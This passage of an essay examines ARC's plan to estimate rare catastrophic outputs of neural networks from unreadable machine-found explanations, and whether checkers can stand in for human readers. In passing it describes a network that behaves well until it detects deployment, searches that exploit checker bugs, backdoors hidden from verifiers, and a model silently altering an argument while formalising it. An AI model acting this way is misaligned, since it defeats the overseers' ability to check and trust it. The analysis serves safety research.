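# Trusting machine-found explanations of neural networks that no human can inspect

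## What is a machine-found explanation, and why could no human read it?

A neural network is a program produced by training rather than written line by line. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which number in the trillions in the largest systems, until its outputs score well on many examples. This gives developers a working system but no explanation of how it works, so they usually learn what it will do by running it. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how neural networks work in terms people can understand.

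The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, wants a different kind of explanation, which is a formal description of a network's structure that a machine finds and another program uses to calculate how the network behaves. No person needs to understand it. The most important calculation for safety is how often the network would do something catastrophic. Anyone who relies on the result needs a reason to believe an explanation that nobody can read, and it isn't obvious what that reason could be.

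### Outputs too rare to sample

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* sets the problem up with a network M, a distribution D that supplies the inputs x, and a program C that labels each output 1 or 0. When C labels outputs as catastrophic or not, ARC calls it a catastrophe detector. The goal is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small to show up in samples.

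The detector can be complex. ARC suggests building one from a group of language models that investigate each output at length. Using a language model as the detector makes even a loose question exact. For example, "the network writes buggy code" becomes "a fixed language model, shown the code and asked whether it has bugs, ends its answer with YES". A network smarter than its detector might fool the detector, but ARC treats that as a separate problem.

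Sampling means drawing inputs from D, running the network on them and counting how often an event occurs. With N samples, an event with probability far below 1/N will almost certainly not occur, so the estimate will be zero whether the true probability is one in a trillion or zero. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that when the probability is below 1/N, sampling does worse than always guessing zero. For a small probability p, sampling has a mean squared error of about p/N, which is larger than the squared error of guessing zero, p², whenever p is less than 1/N.

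Events this rare still matter because a deployed network may receive far more inputs than its developers tested, and even one catastrophe may be unacceptable. The inputs may also change after release, so that events that were very rare in testing become common. ARC worries most about a network that behaves well in training while checking its inputs for signs that it has been deployed. To catch such a network, ARC would widen D until it gave at least a tiny probability to every input the network could receive in deployment. ARC would then estimate how often the detector fires, and even a very low rate could mean that the network is dangerous.

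Running the detector on every output after release may be impractical, because the detector may be far slower than the network. Searching for bad inputs is a better option, and in ARC's own tests on small language models it outperformed methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity. But search cannot find some inputs. ARC gives the hypothetical example of a network that behaves catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody knows how to factor. Developers would want to train that behaviour away but could not write down the input that triggers it. Estimating the probability of an output can work even when search fails. For example, nobody can find an input that makes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, produce a chosen 256-bit output, but treating its outputs as random immediately gives a probability of 2^-256.

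### Three independent conditions

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has a toy case that shows how much structure can save. Suppose that the internals of C reveal that it outputs 1 only when three conditions, P1, P2 and P3, all hold of the network's output. Suppose also that on inputs from D the conditions are independent of one another, and that each holds with probability one in a million. Then

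Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] = 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18.

Direct sampling would need roughly 10^18 runs to get this estimate. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in total, which is some 300 billion times fewer. These are order-of-magnitude figures. A million runs will miss a one-in-a-million event about 37% of the time, and a careful person would want perhaps a hundred times as many, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

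The estimate of 10^-18 is only as good as the claim that the three conditions are independent, and the samples can't establish that claim. They give the probability of each condition separately, which allows the joint probability to be anything from zero to 10^-6. Suppose that whenever P1 holds, there is a one in a thousand chance that P2 and P3 hold as well. The catastrophe probability is then 10^-9, a billion times higher than the estimate. Three million runs would still show a handful of cases of each condition and almost certainly no case of all three. ARC hedges the claim, saying that the conditions are independent up to small random variation that nobody could predict from the structure, but for a number like 10^-18 that variation would have to be very small.

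### The parts, and the word "mechanistic"

The toy case already contains every part of ARC's scheme.

| Part | What it is | In the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Network (M) | The trained system under study | Whatever produces the outputs |
| Distribution (D) | The source of the inputs | Inputs on which the conditions are independent |
| Catastrophe detector (C) | A program, usually itself a neural network, that labels outputs | Fires when P1, P2 and P3 all hold |
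| Explanation (π) | A formal description of structure, which ARC also calls advice | "C needs all three conditions, and they are independent" |
| Estimator (G) | The algorithm that takes the network and the explanation and returns a number | Multiplies three probabilities |
| Explainer (E) | The search process that produces the explanation, possibly during training | Whoever noticed the structure |

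An estimate is mechanistic if the estimator deduces it from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. ARC has no formal definition of the term.

ARC gives an example of how odd such an estimate can look. A network takes n-bit inputs, and the explanation suggests only that its average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2^n, because it counts the hundred inputs it has checked and has no structural reason to change its estimate of 0 for the rest. If the network outputs 1 on every input, this answer is terrible. ARC replies that a short explanation of that fact should then exist, and that the estimator may return 1 only when given that explanation. The scheme's accuracy therefore depends on the quality of the explanation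 π.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's own views, also bans extrapolating about the network's components and any object built out of them. By that standard the toy calculation is only partly mechanistic, since it still samples each condition. The standard is this strict because training selects parameters that look good to the people watching, and a network that misbehaved only after release would pass any test that assumed unseen cases were like those already seen.

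### Why ARC expects an unreadable explanation

A person can follow both the toy case and a small circuit. One such circuit is (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3), where each input is a random bit. A naive estimator gives each bracket a 1/4 probability of being true, multiplies, and gets 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because x2 appears in both brackets. An explanation of this circuit would be a note about the shared input.

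For larger networks, the advice no longer resembles notes. One kind that ARC describes lists the correlations between internal quantities that the estimator should track. For a two-layer network on which ARC has made partial progress, the advice consists of multi-dimensional arrays of polynomial coefficients. An algorithm uses these explanations, which ARC expects to be in some formal language and possibly as large as the network. ARC writes that such an explanation "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net".

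ARC limits an explanation's length to at most proportional to the network's number of parameters. This is partly so that the search for the explanation can keep up with training, and partly because ARC thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more non-redundant structure than its own size. For a network with a trillion parameters, the limit still allows roughly a trillion numbers, which would take a person more than 30,000 years to read at one per second.

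Complexity is a bigger obstacle than length. An encyclopaedia is too long for most people to finish, but readers can divide it up because each article makes sense alone. ARC believes that neural networks in general consist of mathematical structures far too complex for humans to understand fully, in which case dividing up the reading would not help much. ARC doesn't argue for this belief at length.

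A full explanation differs from the goal of almost all other interpretability research, which, as ARC describes it, is for people to gain a partial understanding. Partial understanding is enough for many purposes, but it works poorly for rare outputs. A person could understand how P1, P2 and P3 each work, miss one weak interaction between them, and be wrong about the probability of a rare output by a factor of a billion.

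### Explanatory optimism

Some interpretability researchers hope for the opposite. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a "principle of explanatory optimism", which holds that people can understand the algorithmic structure of any neural network that generalises, meaning one that uses regularities in its training data to handle new inputs. The principle would fail if a network's computation depended on many "alien concepts", which humans could not understand with any amount of effort or translation.

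Under the strong form of the principle, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, provided the system falls within some class of explanatory complexity. Under the weak form, they can understand only most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the idea from the theory of computation, where any universal computer can simulate any other. People may be universal in the same sense, able to understand any intelligence in their class if they have enough time, concise explanations and good tools for memory and thought.

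So far, this is a weak case against ARC. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true, and they leave it to others to define the complexity class. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability needs some version of the principle, since researchers can hardly proceed if they can't understand most of a network's concepts.

The two positions also conflict less than they first appear to. Optimism is about what people could understand given enough time, but a developer deciding whether to release a network does not have 30,000 years. The weak form also would not help with rare outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained as one way to measure "most", and a detector output that equals 1 with probability 10^-18 has a variance of about 10^-18. By that measure, people could understand almost all of a network's behaviour without knowing anything about the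 catastrophe.

The disagreement does matter for what kind of reason a person can have for believing a result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can accept only for outside reasons, such as the oracle's past record or some knowledge of how the prophecy came about. A number computed from an unreadable explanation puts people in much the same position, because they cannot evaluate the explanation even though it exists.

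### Where the work stands in 2026

Nobody has produced an explanation of this kind for a large trained network. ARC's best published results concern untrained networks with random weights, where the estimator needs no explanation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares these results to part of the base case of a proof by induction, expects the step to trained networks to be much more difficult, and describes frontier models as "a long way" off. In the June 2026 account, ARC's researcher says his best guess is that explanations should take the form of certain kinds of compression, but that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which structure has to be turned into advice. He adds that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

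In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the example of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model. People can measure how often it solves maths problems generated from a simple recipe, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

Christiano thinks the plan rests mainly on two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. He bases this on the record of mathematics and physics. When simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm that should succeed 1% of the time succeeds 99% of the time, people have in essentially every case worked out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". The record gives some support to the view that explanations exist, but it is only weak evidence about explanations no human could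 read, because it consists of ones that humans found and understood.

The other bet is that finding an explanation is not too much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used in training, already finds complex behaviours that no person could have designed. Christiano hopes that a similar search, properly set up, could find their explanations. He calls this bet much riskier and gives it less than a 50-50 chance.

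Although he has just chosen to lead the project, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thinks there is a significant probability that a failure would become clear within 6 to 12 months. To reach those goals, ARC would need to find explanations automatically and efficiently, do so for models trained on real-world data, and turn them into estimates good enough to settle questions that sampling cannot reach, even though nobody could confirm those estimates by running the network.

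## Does relying on such an explanation bring back the need to read it?

ARC assumes that nobody will read the explanation. There is a simple argument that somebody will have to read it anyway:

1. The decision to release a network rests on an estimate of how often the network would do something catastrophic.
2. The estimate is only as good as the explanation behind it.
3. A search can return an explanation that is wrong or misleading.
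4. So somebody must check the explanation.
5. Nobody can check an explanation without understanding it.
6. So the explanation must be legible, meaning that a competent person can read it and judge whether it is right.

If the argument works, ARC gains nothing by giving up on human understanding, because it will need that understanding back at the last step.

### Testing the premises

A developer could rely less on the estimate by letting a high estimate block a release but never counting a low one in favour of it. A bad explanation could then cause delays but could not get a dangerous network released. The Alignment Research Center wants to use the estimate for more than blocking releases. It describes a scheme in which developers adjust the distribution D to make catastrophe as likely as possible, while training the network M to make it as unlikely as possible. If the estimate guides this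 training, then training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including one that merely exploits a flaw in the explanation.

An explanation can leave out some of what the estimator can work out itself. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 about 49% of the time, although a naive calculation gives 50%. Only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on about 49% of their 1,024 settings. The explanation needs to state only that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can then find the 49% by trying every setting of the first ten. But if the other bits do matter, trying those settings with the other bits held fixed won't reveal the mistake, and the estimate could be far off.

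A search can return a bad explanation. ARC noticed that if an explanation only has to produce one accurate number, it can consist of just that number. ARC now asks that the same explanation support estimates that are accurate on average for a family of randomly chosen questions. An explanation can also be true but too coarse. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a model that often predicts that a smiling human face will appear on camera. It may do so because it predicts that a person will be there, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. An explanation that fits both cases equally well is no use for safety.

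Somebody needs a good reason to rely on the explanation, and checking it is one way to get one. ARC does not think the estimator has to be able to verify an explanation, at least when the explainer builds it alongside training. It would settle for a guarantee that this process gives accurate estimates on average, and people would then have to check that guarantee.

The argument depends most on its remaining premise, that checking requires understanding, which is also its weakest. Mathematicians accept some proofs because a program has checked them, although no person has read every step. Astronomers rely on radio telescopes, whose signals other instruments must process before anyone can see a picture. Patients act on a radiologist's report about a scan they could not interpret themselves.

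A defender of the argument can reply that somebody understands the scan and the telescope, and that everyone else relies on their understanding. There may be nobody who understands a machine-found explanation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) makes a similar distinction. When scientists divide up a large project, no one person understands all of it, but in most computer simulations the calculations are so fast and complex that even a group could not follow them.

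This is a good reply as far as ordinary expert testimony goes. It doesn't work for computer-checked proofs, where some steps have no human reader at all. Mathematicians understand what the theorem says and how the checking program works, and they accept the proof on that basis. So it is false as a general rule that checking requires understanding, and the argument fails as it stands. ARC still needs some other ground for believing an explanation, and there are several candidates:

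- A small program could check the explanation, as programs already do for proofs.
- A formula could score how well the explanation accounts for the network's behaviour.
- The search that found the explanation could be of a kind that tends to find good ones.
- Estimates based on similar explanations could have a record of being right.
- Another AI system could examine the explanation and vouch for it.

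### What has to be readable

The argument also doesn't distinguish between three things people might want to read: the explanation, the procedure for checking it, and the question it answers. The explanation might be a file of a trillion numbers. The checking procedure might be a program of a few thousand lines, which a competent programmer could read in about a week. The question might fit on a page, such as "How often does this detector output 1 when inputs come from this distribution?"

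Somebody plausibly has to understand the checking procedure, since otherwise they would have no reason to care that an explanation had passed. This doesn't mean they have to understand the explanation.

It is easy to overlook which question a result answers, because the question seems clear already. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) discusses a rescue robot that draws a radiation map for a police officer, who might be searching a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation might come from something else. An officer who doesn't know this could take a clear map to mean the room is safe, even if the map is accurate about every solid object in it. The officer needs to know what the map measures, and could learn that without reading the robot's software.

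Similarly, an estimate of 10^-18 applies to one distribution and one catastrophe detector, and people can state exactly what is being estimated without knowing which catastrophes the detector would miss.

### Why unreadable explanations might be easier to find

ARC thinks that finding a human-comprehensible explanation is probably much harder than finding any explanation. It should be at least as hard, because a search that also accepts unreadable explanations has at least as many ways to succeed. But ARC adds that an explanation that satisfies a person may not qualify as a heuristic argument, which is a formal argument that, unlike a proof, further arguments can overturn. In that respect, ARC's standard could be harder to meet than the usual one.

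ARC also argues that finding an explanation may take no longer than training the network. Take GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, and suppose that "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its text. Suppose too that an explanation of this correlation needs at most 175 billion parameters. A person could not read an explanation that long, but a computer could search for it during training. If training were a blind search through all possible networks, a blind search through all explanations of that size would take no longer. Real training makes many small changes, so the argument requires that whenever one improves the network, a change no larger is enough to update the explanation. ARC thinks that if this works for randomly chosen small changes, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too. Requiring the explanation to stay readable could easily break the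 argument, since nothing in training keeps a network's structure simple enough for a person to follow.

But an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. The explanation for some regularity in a large random grid might be a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules. A search could still find the pattern without much computation. The pattern only matters if it often arises by chance, so a search that simulates about as many random cells as the model does should find it too.

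ARC conjectures from cases like these that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the network. It says only that this looks plausible and that it has found no clear counterexample.

### The "shell game" objection

ARC raises the objection that it may be playing a "shell game", moving the hard part of alignment around and hiding it in the step called "finding explanations". Solving the other steps would then achieve little. ARC calls this step the main technical risk and says its plan still requires solving some of the core problems that mechanistic interpretability researchers already work on.

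Its main reply is that the problem would at least become well posed. Much of the traditional difficulty in alignment is defining what people want. With a formal definition of an explanation and a program that verifies explanations, a computer can score any candidate, so researchers can search using gradient descent or any other method. This would be progress even if the search turned out to be intractable.

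Some actions keep people safe, while others tamper with sensors so that people only look safe. ARC thinks that if no efficient search can find explanations specific enough to separate these actions, the deeper problem may be that no efficient method can learn to tell them apart, even from perfectly labelled examples. ARC had neither a strong argument that the two tasks are feasible in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

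The main reply is reasonable, but it depends on work that ARC has not finished. ARC still has no formal definition of a mechanistic estimate, so the search is not yet well posed. Its later view that explanations need not be verifiable also removes the most obvious way of scoring a single candidate. Even a well-posed search would find only what scores well under the definition. Somebody therefore has to understand the definition well enough to judge whether it captures what people need from an explanation, although reading a definition is far less work than reading a trillion numbers.

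### Epistemic opacity

Scientists already rely on calculations that nobody can follow, such as climate and epidemic simulations. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. What counts as relevant depends partly on the person, since one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to state.

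*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) treats these elements as the steps of a justification. A process is opaque to people who cannot access and check all the steps in the time they have. Anyone can open the file containing an unreadable explanation, but checking it would take longer than a human lifetime.

If speed were the only thing that kept people from examining a computation, more time would solve the problem. Humphreys took this view in 2004, writing that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. He therefore considered the need for speed the root cause of opacity. Since people cannot do without the speed, he concluded that they must stop insisting on transparency.

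ARC worries about the complexity of explanations as well as their length. A person could follow every step of one without understanding anything. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the vast output of a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that the definitions of opacity from Humphreys and from Durán and Formanek are too narrow, and counts resistance to understanding as part of opacity. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not arise from the limits of the person at all. If he is right, even a much more patient and capable reader might not understand the explanation, and insisting on a legible one could mean giving up the estimate.

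### Computational reliabilism and its critics

Durán and Formanek think that people can be justified in believing a simulation's result that they cannot check step by step, if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view "computational reliabilism" and adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from such a machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning.

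If the theory is right, people can be justified in believing an estimate without understanding the explanation. In Goldman's version, a person may rely on a reliable process without knowing that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek also require anyone who thinks a verification method is reliable to be able to give reasons, because a simulation can go wrong if, say, it takes its starting data from a faulty random-number generator. This leads to a chain of processes that each need support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where it ends. For ARC, this means that people still have to read the procedure used to verify the explanation, even if they don't read the explanation itself.

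They list four sources of reliability, which do not transfer equally well to ARC's problem:

| Source | In a simulation | For an estimate of a very rare output |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves the equations correctly, then compare its results with measurements | People can check the program, but they have no measurements to compare |
| Robustness analysis | See whether differently built models agree | People can compare separately found explanations, though similar searches may make the same mistake |
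| Record of successes and failures | Look at how earlier uses turned out | The record covers only cases where somebody learned the right answer |
| Expert knowledge | Ask specialists | No specialist can read the explanation |

Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as stronger than expert knowledge, which they call rather weak on its own. ARC would lose validation in the cases where it most needs support.

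Humphreys later objected that reliabilists count errors without considering how serious they are. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates the objection with the Ariane 5 rocket. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, so it was reliable by a simple count of successes. On Ariane 5, the software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits, and the error led the rocket to destroy itself in flight.

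The objection is especially serious for rare catastrophes. If one network in a thousand is dangerous, a program that labels every network safe is right 99.9% of the time but misses every dangerous one.

Durán replies that a single serious error may be bad luck. He suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions and treating the error as systematic if it recurs. In that case, he says, people should work out which of their reasons for trusting the algorithm was inadequate, incorrect or missing. This advice is sensible for a random hardware fault, but it only helps once somebody has noticed the error. If an estimate is far too low because the explanation contains a false claim of independence, every rerun will give the same low number and nothing will look wrong.

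Schmidt and Blatt accept much of the theory but think it leaves out the people who use the results. A robot's display might read "door, 100%", which a novice will take as certain but a developer will not, so the same output can belong to a process that is reliable for one person but not for another. They also argue that higher stakes should require greater reliability. Most people cannot judge for themselves whether a system is reliable enough, so they need independent certifiers. The certifiers need a "construction model" that lists the main design choices, how the parts fit together and what problems the developers expect. Schmidt and Blatt therefore conclude that computational reliabilism "cannot bypass all issues of transparency". Alvarado (2024) likewise argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that a system's reliability cannot be judged without considering some of its internal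 features.

ARC could probably give certifiers a construction model of the estimator, the search and the detector without making the explanation itself readable. Certifiers would then know what kinds of error to expect, but not whether a particular explanation contains one. In the three-condition example, the fault would be a single false statement inside the explanation, and the construction model would be the same with or without it. Unless the search is good enough to rule out such faults, something has to check the contents of each explanation, even if no person can.

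## Can a small checking program replace the reader, as it does for proofs?

Programs already check mathematical proofs that no person could read. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, such as "from A and 'if A then B', conclude B". The checking program checks every step against the rules. If every step passes and the rules are sound, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, however long the proof is and whoever or whatever produced it.

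This works because checking is often much easier than finding. Nobody knows how to factor the number RSA-2048, but anyone with the factors could confirm them with a single multiplication. Similarly, a proof search can use enormous amounts of computing and methods nobody understands, while the kernel, the part of the checker that tests the steps, stays small enough for a programmer to read.

A checker of this kind would catch the fault in the three-condition example. A proof has to derive the independence of P1, P2 and P3 from the network's parameters rather than just state it, and no sound derivation exists if the claim is false.

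### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first had to decide what to make of such proofs in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used about 1,200 hours of computer time to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. If any map needed a fifth colour, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and argued that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. A computer then checked the arrangements one at a time and confirmed that none could appear in it, so no map needs a fifth colour.

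In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that computers are reliable, much as belief in a laboratory result rests partly on evidence that the instruments are. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. When Simon starts to announce results whose proofs nobody else can follow, his colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form.

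Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He holds that people are entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true unless they have a reason to doubt it, and he extends this to computers. On his view, a mathematician needs eyesight to read a printout, but her eyesight isn't part of the justification, just as it isn't when she reads a colleague's proof. Knowledge of the theorem can therefore still be a priori, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on experience.

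A developer who wants to know whether a network is safe has little reason to care whether the knowledge is a priori. The condition in Burge's account matters more, because people are entitled by default to accept a result only when they have no reason to doubt it. A search that keeps whatever passes the check and discards the rest gives them a reason to doubt its results from the start, so they can no longer rely on that entitlement.

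Later work on the theorem gave a better answer to the worry about Simon. In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997), Neil Robertson and three colleagues reported that even the part of the original proof meant to be checked by hand was so tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had checked all of it. They wrote a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal version of the whole argument in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. A reader who trusts Coq's kernel and understands the statement of the theorem doesn't have to follow the human part or trust the original programs. Anyone with a checker can test Gonthier's file, so nobody has to take his word for the result as Simon's colleagues had to take Simon's.

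### A proof of 200 terabytes

Some proofs are far too long for a person to read. One such proof settles the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether someone could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

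Anyone can easily confirm the possible half by testing every triple in their colouring. For the impossible half, they had to rule out 2^7825 colourings. They split the problem into about a million cases and ran a solver on 800 processor cores for about two days. The solver's proof was about 200 terabytes, which would take a person over 6 million years to read at one character per second.

The solver is a complicated program that might contain mistakes, so a separate, simpler program checked its proof. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2019), in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, later checked the proof again with a program that had been formally proved correct in Coq. People still had to confirm that the solver had worked on the right problem. This part stayed readable because a short program can generate the constraints, one pair for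 each triple.

### The mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. According to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the share of results with a complete Lean proof as 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third.

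Readers have much less reason to trust the results that lack a machine-checked proof. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI warned that some of them could contain problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries about possibly serious errors in the unverified ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof checker would catch this kind of error even when a tired reader missed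 it.

Checkers find such mistakes in human work too. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over tens of thousands of pages, and no reader had ever fully understood it. Quanta Magazine reports that the start-up Axiom Math used AI to translate it into a formal proof, and that the company says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while doing so.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the help of the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional proof, because a printed version would be too long for anyone to check. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and said the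 next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof. If that verdict holds up, people have good reason to believe one of the most important results in mathematics even though its proof is unreadable and came from an untrusted source.

### What was proved

A checker confirms that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they think it means. This can be easy even when the proof is very long. One of OpenAI's results restricts where a function closely tied to the prime numbers can equal zero. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery. Four days after the release, they also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

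A theorem can look right and still prove nothing if its assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Rute (2025) warned on a forum for Lean users that an AI system could make a bad proof look believable just by placing inconsistent assumptions before the theorem. He also advised readers to be suspicious of every extra axiom, which is a statement the checker accepts without proof.

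People may also assume that a successful check covers more than it does. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors without noting the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof but had not checked the original argument.

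They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. The main result may still be correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but with a different proof from the paper's, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

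ARC would mostly avoid this trap, since a machine-found explanation starts out in a formal language and needs no translation. The trap would return if somebody attached a readable summary for reassurance, because the explanation could pass every check while the summary was wrong. A human would also still need to read the formal question, and a question about catastrophes is much harder to state formally than a theorem about prime numbers.

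### Bugs in the checker

A checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports that Kumar gave no starting number that never reaches 1, and that he later realised his method could make Lean accept a contradiction, from which anyone could prove anything. Lean's kernel had skipped a check on certain unused parameters. The developers proposed a fix about an hour after receiving the bug report.

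Several groups have written their own kernels for Lean, because independent programs are unlikely to share a bug. This protects well against accidents, but a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted Kumar's proof. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, it did so because of a second, unrelated bug.

Six days earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Only untrusted code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, so it did not affect people who used the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The bug behind the Collatz proof did get past that tool, according to the notes published with its fix (Lean, 2026).

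A search for something that passes a checker is more dangerous than a careless mathematician, because it continues until something passes, possibly by exploiting a bug. People can reduce the risk by keeping the kernel small, running several independent kernels, and rechecking old results whenever somebody finds a bug. Running the check on different machines also guards against hardware faults. None of this requires anyone to read the proof. After the Collatz episode, I would be surprised if a false proof of something important survived these checks for long.

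### Checking proofs about neural networks

People already use programs called verifiers to try to prove things about trained networks, usually that no small change to an input will change the network's answer. These verifiers have had serious bugs. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited the way computers round numbers to build networks that a leading verifier wrongly certified as robust. They also showed that someone could use the same weakness to hide a backdoor in any network without the verifier detecting it.

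If a verifier finds a bad input, anyone can confirm it by running the network, but if it reports that there are none, people have to trust the verifier. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, changed a verifier called Marabou so that it also produces a certificate that no bad input exists. The method relies on the fact that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an impossible result, such as 0 ≤ −1. Finding the right weights can take a long search, but a checker only has to compute the sum. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the method worked in almost all cases and added little computing time.

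### The compact proofs experiment

These certificates mostly cover small regions around particular inputs. The nearest thing to a checked explanation of a network's behavior on all its inputs is in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). They trained 151 copies of a tiny transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each copy had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and on average they were right 99.92% of the time.

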